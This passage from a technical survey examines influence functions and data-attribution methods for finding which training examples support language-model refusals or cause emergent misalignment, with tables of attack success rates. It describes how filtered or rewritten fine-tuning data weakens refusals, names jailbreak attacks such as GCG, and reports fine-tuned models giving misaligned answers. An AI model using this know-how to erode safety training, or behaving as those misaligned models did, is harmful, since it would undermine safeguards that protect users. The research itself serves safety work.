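The first term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on the training data. The middle term rewards a higher loss on *z*, which undoes some of what the model learned from it. The last term is the damping penalty. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. If *y* is the new output on example *i*, *yˢ* is the trained model's output and *Lᵢ* is the loss as a function of the output, then

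Dᵢ = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

For the squared loss ½(y − t)², this simplifies to ½(y − yˢ)², which doesn't depend on the correct answer *t* and measures only how far the output y is from the trained model's own prediction yˢ. For a language model, this has the same effect as replacing the training text with the probabilities that the trained model assigns.

The earlier example of fitting a mean shows how the PBRF differs from retraining. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, and without the 10 it is 2.5. Suppose training stopped early, at 3. Retraining to convergence without the 10 changes the result by −0.5, because finishing the training adds 1 and removing the value subtracts 1.5. The PBRF without damping leaves out the unfinished training and gives −1.75. The influence function calculated at 3 gives −1.4. With thousands of values instead of five, the last two figures would be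 almost equal.

On handwritten digits, influence estimates of the change in test loss had these correlations with the three alternatives (Pearson, then Spearman):

| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55, 0.01 | 0.22, 0.35 | 0.98, 0.99 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09, −0.06 | 0.02, 0.09 | 0.81, 0.76 |

The individual figures are imprecise because they are based on only 20 deletions. The perceptron's −0.55 probably reflects a few extreme values, since the matching rank correlation is 0.01. But the difference between the columns is much too large to be explained by the small sample or a few extreme values.

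The PBRF suits an investigator who wants to know which examples support a deployed model's refusals. It is the wrong measure for a developer deciding whether to drop some refusals from the next training run, because nothing in that run will keep the new model's predictions close to the old one's. Customer fine-tuning falls between these cases. It starts from the trained parameters and lasts a limited time, but usually has no penalty for changing the model's earlier predictions.

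Even when influence scores pass a test against retraining, they may be reliable only for ranking. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* validated its scores by training 270 small language models with different groups of data removed, but it cautions that the scores need not predict the size of an effect.

### Accuracy that fades during training

In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examined five assumptions behind influence functions and found ways around four of them, including convexity and an invertible Hessian. The fifth, that a small change in an example's weight produces a proportionally small change in the final parameters, becomes less plausible the longer training lasts.

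Suppose two runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but one gives an example a small extra weight *u*. If *R* is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance between the final parameters is at most

C × u × R × (1 + e^(2AR)).

*C* limits how much the extra weight can change the gradient, and *A* limits how quickly the loss and its gradient change as the parameters move. The exponential growth here is the same kind that makes stability bounds useless for long runs with large steps.

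Schioppa and colleagues also saw this growth in practice when they gave extra weight to 16 training examples and continued training BERT (a language model) on a sentiment task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. In both, the distance between runs grew exponentially with *R*, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the fitted exponent in the slower phase was between 30 and 130. At an exponent of 100 and a learning rate of 0.00002, the distance would multiply by about 2.7 every 500 steps.

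They then slightly lowered the weight of one training example at a time and compared the changes in test loss with the influence scores. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it started lower and declined steadily. Batch order and all other sources of randomness were the same in every run, so differences between seeds cannot explain the decline.

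Influence scores can still guide short interventions. Schioppa and colleagues tried to correct individual mistakes by relabeling the 50 most influential examples and fine-tuning for at most 50 steps. On the sentiment task, this worked far better than relabeling random examples with the same original label, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate by only 2% on average. Scores computed on a released model might likewise predict the first steps of a customer's fine-tuning better than the end.

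Fading is not inevitable, as the accuracy of MAGIC over entire, suitably smooth runs shows.

### Influence functions without a convex loss

The formula itself does not depend on a convex loss. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this by starting from unrolled differentiation, which differentiates through every step of training, as REPLAY does. They show that as training continues, the derivative of the parameters with respect to an example's weight approaches

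−H⁺∇ℓ(z) + a component in the flat directions of the loss.

*H⁺* inverts the Hessian only in directions with curvature, so the first part is the ordinary influence function. The loss may have many minima, and each run has its own influence function at the minimum it reaches.

The theorem replaces convexity with other conditions. The learning rate must shrink toward zero, but slowly enough that its sum over all steps is infinite. Training must settle quickly into a local minimum, and the example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions there. If training instead approaches a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions, the derivative is expected to grow without limit.

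In a small network that predicts concrete strength, the correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and those of influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The correlation was higher for small learning rates. The flat directions, which influence functions ignore, barely affected the measurement.

This result makes a low correlation with a single retrained model weaker evidence against influence estimates, because they can describe the distribution of retrained models well without predicting any particular run. A researcher can check this by training many models, shifting each by its own influence estimate, and comparing the resulting distribution with that of models retrained without the example.

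The theorem does not justify every practical use of the estimates. Safety fine-tuning often ends after a few passes through the data, long before the limit the theorem describes. The theorem also covers only the derivative, not the effect of removing an example completely.

### Harmful examples ranked no better than chance

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether influence functions can find harmful fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned chat models with 7 billion parameters on 20 harmful answers mixed with benign ones. With 230 benign answers in the mix, Llama 2's attack success rate rose from 0.24% to 90.48%. Benign answers alone raised it only to 0.48%, so the harmful answers as a group were responsible for the increase.

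The researchers then searched the training data for the sources of the fine-tuned models' harmful answers. They used two approximations of the influence function, DataInf and LiSSA, and a plain gradient product. When half of the training data was harmful, the top-ranked example for Llama 2 was harmful in 92.5% to 95% of cases. When 8% was harmful, the figure fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, below the 8% expected from random selection. Mistral's results were somewhat better, at 10% to 21%. For one answer about insider trading, DataInf's top-ranked example was a set of tips on recycling paper.

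A simpler method, RepSim, compares the model's internal activations on the training example and the test case. Its top-ranked example was harmful in at least 96% of cases in the same mixture. But its 20 highest-ranked examples included only 51% of the harmful data for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral, so it is better at finding one harmful example than at finding them all. Because RepSim measures similarity, it also doesn't show how the model would behave if the example were missing from the training data.

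Li and colleagues propose three reasons for the failure:

- When the Hessian has few directions with substantial curvature, damping makes its inverse close to a constant multiple of the identity matrix. The influence function then reduces to a gradient product.
- It is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients near the end of training are unstable.
- A change in parameters may not reflect a change in behavior. Fine-tuning on benign or harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters equally far, by 0.13, but changed the attack success rate by 0.24 or 90.71 percentage points.

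The argument about damping explains why all three gradient-based methods gave similar results, but it is incomplete because the few curved directions may be the ones that matter, as they were in Mlodozeniec and colleagues' concrete example. The argument about parameters is weaker. An influence function uses the direction of the movement as well as its length, so two movements of length 0.13 can have very different predicted effects on refusals.

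The test is also valid only if each harmful answer is individually influential. Any one of the 20 might be redundant because they are similar, and Li and colleagues did not retrain without each in turn. But redundancy does not explain why unrelated benign examples ranked higher. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites further studies in which influence estimates corresponded weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

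### Evidence diluted across documents and tokens

Researchers can know which training documents taught a model something by teaching it facts that exist nowhere else. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The model learned the outputs of invented functions in one task and invented rules for sorting objects into queues in the other. Their benchmark, CATT, measures recall. If *N* documents teach a fact, recall is the share of them that appear among the *N* highest-ranked documents.

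Recall fell as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50. On the function task, TRAK's recall dropped from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's dropped from 0.70 to 0.45. All other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35. On the sorting task, no gradient-based method exceeded 0.32. Adding more facts while keeping the number of documents per fact constant affected recall less.

Yu and colleagues also added distractors, documents that resembled the test question but concerned an irrelevant function. TRAK's recall fell to nearly zero at every level of repetition, and EK-FAC's fell too. BM25, a standard keyword search, performed well because the functions and rules had distinctive names. Keyword search would probably do worse on safety data, since a harmful request can use ordinary words.

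Part of the problem is the loss. If a model assigns probability *p* to the correct token, the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. The two gradients point in the same direction, but

cross-entropy gradient = (1 − p) × log-odds gradient.

For a token with a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the logits is about a hundredth as long as for a token with a probability near zero. Once the model has learned a fact, the token that states it may therefore contribute almost nothing to the document's score, while less predictable words dominate. Averaging over all the tokens in the document dilutes the remaining evidence further. This is a particular concern for refusals, because a well-trained model is usually confident of a refusal's opening words.

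The remedy is to use log-odds gradients and to average only the highest token scores. In the hardest version of the function task, with 50 documents per fact and distractors, the gradient product had these recalls:

| Loss | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The starting value of 0.01 is what random selection would give. Across all the tasks, the two changes together raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

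The gains were smaller on FTRACE-TREX, an existing set of factual questions. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained, and measured the drop in accuracy. When they removed the most documents, log-odds gradients increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using log-odds gradients and keeping only the top tokens increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient product. Under the log-odds loss, keeping only the top tokens changed the result by at most six points in either direction.

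These changes improve the search for relevant documents, but the scores no longer estimate the effect of a small change in an example's weight. Cross-entropy gives a small gradient to a token the model already predicts confidently, which reflects how little the model would change if trained on it again. The benchmark also uses single-token answers, while a harmful answer may be hundreds of tokens long. Developers usually have no known sources to help them choose how many tokens to keep.

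### Disagreement between methods

A developer might take agreement among several methods as evidence that an example's influence is real. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

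Methods that used the same kind of information produced moderately similar rankings, while those that used different kinds agreed little. The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. This pattern was similar across all seven models, so it is unlikely to result from the quirks of a single model.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75%, compared with 50% for guessing, only when both methods came from the same group. For methods from different groups, it exceeded 65% only when they paired shared words with embeddings. They recommend that anyone who needs a proxy that takes less compute choose one from the same group as the original method.

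That advice needs some caution. Gradient products predicted the choices of a Hessian-based method well, even though the average rank correlation between the two methods was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on pairs of documents without agreeing on the whole ranking. But their test fits a separate coefficient for each test case, and because this coefficient can be negative, two methods with exactly opposite rankings would count as perfectly predictable. Reversed rankings in some cases could therefore explain the result. In safety work, such a reversal would make a protective example look harmful.

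Agreement within a group of related methods is also weak evidence of accuracy, because the methods share weaknesses. For instance, all methods that use cross-entropy gradients give little weight to tokens the model already predicts with high probability. Agreement between a gradient-based method and an unrelated one is more informative, but confirming that removing an example changes the model requires retraining without it.

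### Checks to run

The likely cause of a problem determines which check is most useful:

| Symptom | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Little correlation with retraining | Noisy reference values, or a question retraining does not answer | Retrain on random subsets with several seeds |
| Top-ranked examples look irrelevant | Heavy damping or confident tokens | Compare with random selection and keyword search |
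| Rankings change between models or methods | Training randomness or different notions of influence | Repeat the scores across seeds and methods |
| Single removals have no effect | Redundant examples | Remove groups of increasing size |

**Random-subset retraining.** *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) computes the linear datamodeling score for GPT-2 from 100 subsets, each containing half of a small text dataset. It reuses other researchers' published retraining results, so it can test every method on the same subsets without training more models. A developer could build a similar collection of retraining results for a safety dataset.

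Training randomness lowers the measured correlation between predictions and results, so the number of runs per subset matters a lot. Suppose the choice of subset moves the average attack success rate with a standard deviation of 1 point, while results for the same subset vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even perfect predictions would then have an expected correlation with the results of only about 0.45 with one run per subset, compared with about 0.85 with ten. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives a correction for this noise, but converting it to a rank correlation requires assuming that predictions and outcomes are normally distributed.

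A high score still leaves interactions between examples untested. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that examples can have the same individual scores even when the relationship between data and outcomes differs. The two duplicate refusals in the earlier example each had a Shapley value of 14 percentage points. Two independent refusals would have the same values if removing each one added 14 points to the attack success rate, so the scores cannot distinguish duplicate refusals from independent ones.

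Testing single examples is possible but requires far more runs. *LoRIF* (2026) chose 50 examples at random before computing any scores, which avoids testing only the top of the ranking. It removed them one at a time from the training data of a small GPT-2 model and repeated everything with 50 paired seeds, for 2,550 runs in total. Even this careful test measures only leave-one-out effects, which *Under the Influence* (2026) notes tend to miss group effects.

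Removing the 100 top-ranked examples may weaken refusals just because the dataset is smaller. As a baseline, the developer should therefore also retrain with the same seeds after removing 100 random examples instead. For safety data, the random examples should match the top-ranked ones in category and have similar lengths. Otherwise a method could beat the baseline just by distinguishing refusals from other text, which a keyword search can also do.

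The developer can compute the scores on models from several training runs with different seeds and keep only the examples that rank highly in most of them. The scores can also be compared with those from a second method, which should use a different source of information, such as internal activations. The signs of the scores need checking as well as the ranks. If the methods disagree, retraining without each method's top-ranked group in turn will show which method better predicts the behavior in question.

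In a dose-response test, the developer removes groups of increasing size from the top of the ranking, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 examples, and retrains after each removal. Yu and colleagues used eight seeds for each removal in their factual test. Doing the same here, with a random baseline at each size and eight models trained on the full data, would take 72 runs. If attack success rates vary between seeds by 2 points, eight independent runs per arm would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 points.

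If the scores are informative, the damage should generally grow as the developer removes more examples, and it should exceed the damage from random removal. Roughly proportional growth supports adding up the scores to estimate a group's effect. If the damage stays flat and then rises suddenly, the early removals may have taken out redundant copies. If removing the top-ranked groups does no more damage than removing random ones at any size, the developer has no evidence that the ranking identifies the examples the refusals depend on.

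## What attribution has shown about safety behavior

Researchers have studied refusals and emergent misalignment mostly by scoring the training examples, removing or selecting a large group, and retraining. These experiments show that some groups of examples matter much more than others of the same size, but they show much less about how changing a single example would affect a model's behavior.

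### Harmless-looking data that weakens refusals

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples from Alpaca and Dolly, two general instruction datasets from which they had filtered out harmful content. They then gave the model 520 harmful requests, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 0%. Averaged over five seeds, the rates afterwards were:

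| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 examples selected by internal activations | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 examples selected by gradients | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

The figure of over 70% came from internal activations, although Reddy and colleagues attribute it to gradients. For comparison, 100 explicitly harmful examples gave 65.8%. The selected Alpaca examples also did more damage than the whole dataset, but the full-dataset runs made one pass through the data instead of five and used larger batches.

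Retraining also exposed a faulty ranking. With one version of the gradient method, the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate to 46.6%, far above the random figure, but the 100 lowest-ranked raised it to 53.1%. A developer who tested only the highest-ranked examples would have concluded that the method worked. With the final version, the lowest-ranked examples produced an attack success rate of 3.8%.

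The new stage of training in this experiment used only the selected examples. In October 2026, Reddy and colleagues tested whether removing such examples from a large dataset would make models trained on it safer. They used Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, and scored each one by how closely its gradient resembled the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers. They computed all the gradients with one small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. They then removed the highest-scoring 20% of examples and called the rest SafeTulu.

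They then fine-tuned four other models on each version of the data, with three seeds, and attacked them with GCG, a method that searches for a string of text that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Full data | Random 20% removed | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
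| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues report a reduction of "up to 22%", which is relative to the full-data rate and corresponds to 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. The rate was 2.7 to 15 points lower with SafeTulu than with random removal. The difference was 2.7 to 6 points against ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to the harmful request over several turns.

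Filtering by content worked less well. Reddy and colleagues had a language model rate every example for safety and removed the worst 20%, but the GCG rates were only 1 to 5 points below those for random removal. Their implementation of He and colleagues' gradient method helped the two smaller Qwen and Llama models by about 5 points but made almost no difference for the other two. A score that identifies the 100 most damaging examples may therefore be a poor way to choose which fifth of a large dataset to remove.

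The benefit also depends on how much data the filter removes. For Llama 3.2 1B, the rate fell from 38.0% to 30.3% as the share removed rose to 20%, but rose again to 39.0% when the share reached 40%. One possible reason is that the filter also removes safety training. At the 20% setting, it removed about 40% of the examples from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, two sources of safety data in Tulu 3, including some plain refusals. A refusal has the same subject as an unsafe answer to the same request, which may be enough to make their gradients similar.

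Reddy and colleagues use their scores only to rank examples. They left out the curvature correction because, they write, they do not need calibrated influence estimates or predictions of how removing an example would change the loss. The data they removed contained more arithmetic stories, simple programming tasks and failed attempts to run code than the data they kept. They describe these patterns as suggestive because they did not remove each type of example separately and retrain.

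Other methods use different measures of risk. IF-Guide (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to make language models less toxic. DataShield (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift a model's activations in a direction associated with compliance.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, give each example a continuous risk score. They compare the parameter update from one training step on the example with two directions, one toward a model trained on harmful data and one toward a model trained to be safe. They report that the scores carry over to models of other families and sizes.

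A score based on one step from the starting model does not give the size of an effect, because a step in the harmful direction can do little damage early in training and a lot later. In one experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples at first moved its parameters quickly in the harmful direction, but its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, yet the safety score dropped below 1.

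### Examples that cause emergent misalignment

Linking insecure code to harmful answers about unrelated subjects is a harder test of attribution, because the two share no obvious content. Reddy and colleagues scored the 6,000 insecure-code examples from Betley's team and 6,000 matching secure ones. Each example's score was the similarity between its gradient and the gradients of harmful answers that the misaligned model had given to non-programming questions. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

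After the insecure-code training, the AUC was 0.604 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.865 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 0.552 and 0.431 before it. The method therefore seems better suited to diagnosing a misaligned model than to screening data in advance. In this test, Reddy and colleagues did not retrain the models with any examples removed. The test shows that gradients can distinguish the two kinds of code, but not that the highest-scoring insecure examples caused the most misalignment.

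Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, checked their rankings by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on four datasets, each half benign and half misaligned. The misaligned halves contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to math problems. A language model then rated, from 0 to 100, how evil or sycophantic the fine-tuned models' answers were.

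An ordinary influence function can measure a training example's effect on a particular answer, so incidental wording in that answer may affect how examples are ranked. Concept Influence measures the example's effect on an internal direction that represents a trait. In one case, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The ordinary influence function gave high scores to groups of training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence gave high scores to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

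In every setting, removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the trait score, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on the full insecure-code mixture gave an evil score near 1, and training only on its top-ranked examples gave a score about ten times as high. However, the main comparisons are between attribution methods, not with random removal. Also, half of each dataset was benign, so a method could do well just by recognizing the bad half.

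Kowal and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on all of it raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. The fastest method measures only how strongly an example activates the trait direction. When they used it to choose the safest 5% of the data, the evil score was 0.8 and the model followed instructions as well as with the full dataset. Training on less data may itself lower the evil score, so a random 5% would be the right baseline for judging the ranking.

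Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used datasets in which every example was bad. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful or incorrect advice about cars, careers or education, and tested it on 44 questions. They repeated each filtering experiment 12 times, with different initial parameters and data orders. For career advice, the results were approximately:

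| Examples removed | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | 45% |
| Most influential 20% | 40% |
| Least influential 20% | 55% |

WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content, was worse than influence scores at identifying the examples that contribute most to misalignment. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate to only 47%. In another test, where half of the advice was good, WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for the EK-FAC influence scores. But filtering by influence changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard, so being better at recognizing bad advice did not make WildGuard better at finding the advice that contributes most to misalignment.

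Paulo and colleagues also divided the ranked data into tenths and trained a separate set of models on each. Models trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 points above that of models trained on a random tenth, and those trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points below it. Across the tenths in between, the rate mostly followed the ranking. Testing every tenth gives better evidence than comparing only the two extremes, because a method could identify a few unusual examples at each end and still be useless for the rest.

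Some of the difference comes from how well the model learns the narrow task. When trained on only the least influential 20% of the data, the model gave bad advice within the training domain slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for the full dataset. Influence correlated moderately with ratings of how wrong or overconfident the advice was, but selecting data by those ratings had a smaller effect than selecting it by influence. Paulo and colleagues found no convincing explanation for why some bad advice is more influential.

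The results also show that the data is redundant. Training on a random 295 of the 5,900 examples (5%) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. If almost any few hundred examples are enough, deleting one from the full dataset should have almost no effect, even if it ranks first.

### Tracing misaligned personas to pretraining text

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona the model learned in pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the kind of text these personas come from. They studied one Llama, one Qwen and two Gemma models, all open and with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find those that became more active after fine-tuning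 on subtly harmful advice.

The researchers then artificially increased these features in models that were still aligned. Increasing just one feature, which is normally active during attempts to turn the assistant evil, made 62% of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

Next, they ranked one million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking or cynical commentary. The models' pretraining data is not public, so the documents came from another model's pretraining dataset. High activation also does not prove that a document taught the model the feature.

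Fine-tuning on the top-ranked documents produced few misaligned answers. After an automatic cleanup that kept the documents' content and tone, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Misaligned answers were more common when GPT-4o-mini used the documents as inspiration for new question-and-answer pairs. After fine-tuning on 1,000 of these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the pairs came from random documents.

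Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high as with random documents (95% interval 1.5 to 3.5). Every experiment used the same seed, so the interval does not account for randomness in training. The subject of the documents clearly made some difference, and so did either the question-and-answer format or the model-written style, though the experiment could not separate those last two. It also did not show that removing such documents from pretraining would prevent emergent misalignment, because Vetter and colleagues only added data in fine-tuning.

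### How far models agree on which examples matter

Paulo and colleagues repeated their filtering experiment on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. In all ten, removing the most influential examples left the model less misaligned than removing the least influential ones. But the most and least influential examples often differed between models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 for the automotive advice, and some correlations were negative for the career and educational advice.

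The disagreement affected the results of retraining. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with another model's scores, the filter was generally less effective than with OLMo's own. Models from the same family were not clearly better substitutes than models from different families.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* ranked 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention (declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer). Two models from the same family, OLMo 2 1B and OLMo 2 7B, shared 41.5% of their 1,600 top-ranked examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. But between 12.5% and 15.2% of Gemma 3 4B's 1,600 lowest-ranked examples were among the 1,600 highest-ranked for each of the other models, so the scores predict that those examples have opposite effects in different models.

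Attribution scores computed with another model's gradients can be worse than chance. When Reddy and colleagues used their fine-tuned Qwen model to score the insecure code against Mistral's harmful answers, the AUC fell to 0.247, so secure code usually scored higher. A filter based on those scores would have removed mostly the wrong examples. Mistral's gradients, however, gave an AUC of 0.832 with Qwen's harmful answers, almost as high as with Mistral's own answers.

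Yet the SafeTulu scores, which came from one small Qwen model, also improved the safety of Llama and Olmo models. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the indirect link between insecure code and broad misalignment varies more between models than a general loss of refusals does. A developer who wants to use a small model's scores for a large one should therefore test whether they transfer for each behavior.

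### Deleting an example and rewriting its answer

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* also tested whether influence scores predict the effects of different changes to the same examples. The experiments used four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and 64,000 examples from Tulu 3. The researchers used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on the log-probability of abstaining, and took 1,600 examples, or 2.5% of the data, from each end of the ranking. They then retrained each model after deleting these examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their answers, with the data in the same order in every run.

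Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects. Neither reliably did more than the same change to random examples, and some effects were the opposite of those predicted. Larger weights did not help, and changing the number of examples to 800 or 3,200 produced no consistent trend.

Replacing the answers with abstentions had much stronger effects, which generally grew with the number of examples. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained:

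| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Replacing the answers with statements of compliance made the models abstain less often. The influence ranking also produced better targets for rewriting than simpler methods did. One of those methods chose the examples whose activations were most similar to those for unanswerable questions, but many of these examples already contained an abstention, which left little to change.

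The researchers repeated the experiment with safety refusals in OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the safety score was 84.1% with the original data, 82.5% after they deleted the examples with the most positive influence on refusal, and 80.6% after they deleted random examples. Replacing the answers in the high-influence examples with statements of compliance lowered the score to 41.6%, and doing the same with random examples lowered it to 63.1%.

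On a second set, from WildJailbreak, rewriting the high-influence examples in the same way lowered the score from 79.2% to 33.4%, and rewriting random ones lowered it to 34.6%. Selecting examples by influence therefore made almost no difference on WildJailbreak, though it made a large one on HarmBench. Much of the damage came from putting 1,600 compliant answers into the training data, whichever examples they replaced.

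The influence formula helps explain why deletion and rewriting can have such different effects, because the estimated effect of rewriting also depends on the score of the new answer. A refusal the model already predicts confidently has a small gradient, so deleting it should change little. A compliant answer to the same request would be much less probable and could have a much larger gradient.

Suppose a refusal contributes 1 unit toward refusing, and a compliant answer in its place would contribute 10 units toward complying. Deleting the refusal then moves the model by 1 unit, but replacing it with the compliant answer moves the model by 11. Influence scores for the original data would include only the 1. The researchers found a shift of this kind when they used the original model and its curvature to score the abstentions they had written. The scores rose sharply, and those of the lowest-ranked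 examples changed from negative to positive.

A low influence score is therefore evidence only that deleting the example would have little effect, and the deletion experiments show that even this prediction can be unreliable. The score does not measure how the model would change if a careless annotator or an attacker changed the example's answer. To estimate that risk, a developer would also have to score plausible replacement answers, then retrain with some of them to check the estimates.

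These results are consistent with the successful filtering experiments, which removed a much larger share of the data. SafeTulu and the bad-advice experiments both removed 20%. When Reddy and colleagues removed only 5%, Llama 3.2 1B's attack success rate fell by 3 points, which is too little to distinguish from noise with three seeds. The bad-advice datasets were also narrow, so a large part of each pushed the model in a similar direction. In a varied dataset such as Tulu 3, many remaining examples may make up for the 1,600 removed.

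### Rankings, groups and single examples

The best-supported claim is that researchers can rank training examples by how much they contribute to a safety behavior. The strongest evidence is the experiment that split the bad-advice data into tenths, because retraining tested the whole ranking. The AUC for insecure code is weaker evidence because it measures only how well the ranking separates two kinds of data. A ranking that works for one model or one kind of change may fail for another.

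Researchers have also shown that they can filter groups of examples and change a model's behavior by more than random removal would. The groups contained hundreds to hundreds of thousands of examples, so the average effect per example was usually tiny:

| Change | Examples | Difference from random selection | Average per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on selected harmless examples (He and colleagues) | 100 | 58 points | 0.58 points |
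| Rewriting influential answers, HarmBench (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*) | 1,600 | 21.5 points | 0.013 points |
| Removing influential bad advice (Paulo and colleagues) | 1,180 | 5 points | 0.004 points |
| Removing data similar to unsafe answers, Qwen 3 1.7B (Reddy and colleagues) | 188,000 | 15 points | 0.00008 points |

The last column divides a group's effect equally among its examples. This doesn't estimate leave-one-out effects, because the actual effects may be concentrated in a few examples or appear only when many are missing. The rows also use different models and measurement functions. Still, the averages suggest that an example matters far more in a fine-tuning set of 100 than in a dataset of nearly a million.

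None of these studies measured the effect of a single example on refusals or misalignment. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this ground truth because the retraining needed to obtain it would take a great deal of compute. If misalignment rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting an effect of 0.004 points with independent runs would take about 4 million runs per arm. MAGIC could in principle estimate such small effects with far less computation, but Ilyas and Engstrom did not test it on safety behavior.

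## Finding the smallest set of examples that changes a safety verdict

A developer often has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model refuses enough harmful requests to be released. One way to measure fragility is to find the smallest number of training examples whose removal would reverse that decision. This number describes the worst case, so it can be small even when removing random examples doesn't change the decision.

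### Counting down to a threshold

Trying every group is hopeless, since 6,000 examples contain about 65 quintillion groups of six. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a shortcut for checking the conclusions of economics studies:

1. Use an influence function to estimate how far removing each data point would move the result.
2. Sort the points by how far their removal pushes the result toward the threshold.
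3. Add up the effects from the top of the list until the total crosses the threshold.
4. Remove those points, refit the model and check whether the conclusion has changed.

Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests and the developer requires at least 95%. The largest estimated drops in the refusal rate from removing single training examples are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. The first five add up to 1.9 points, which would leave the rate at 95.1%. The sixth brings the total to 2.1 points and the rate to 94.9%, so the smallest set that changes the verdict has an estimated six examples.

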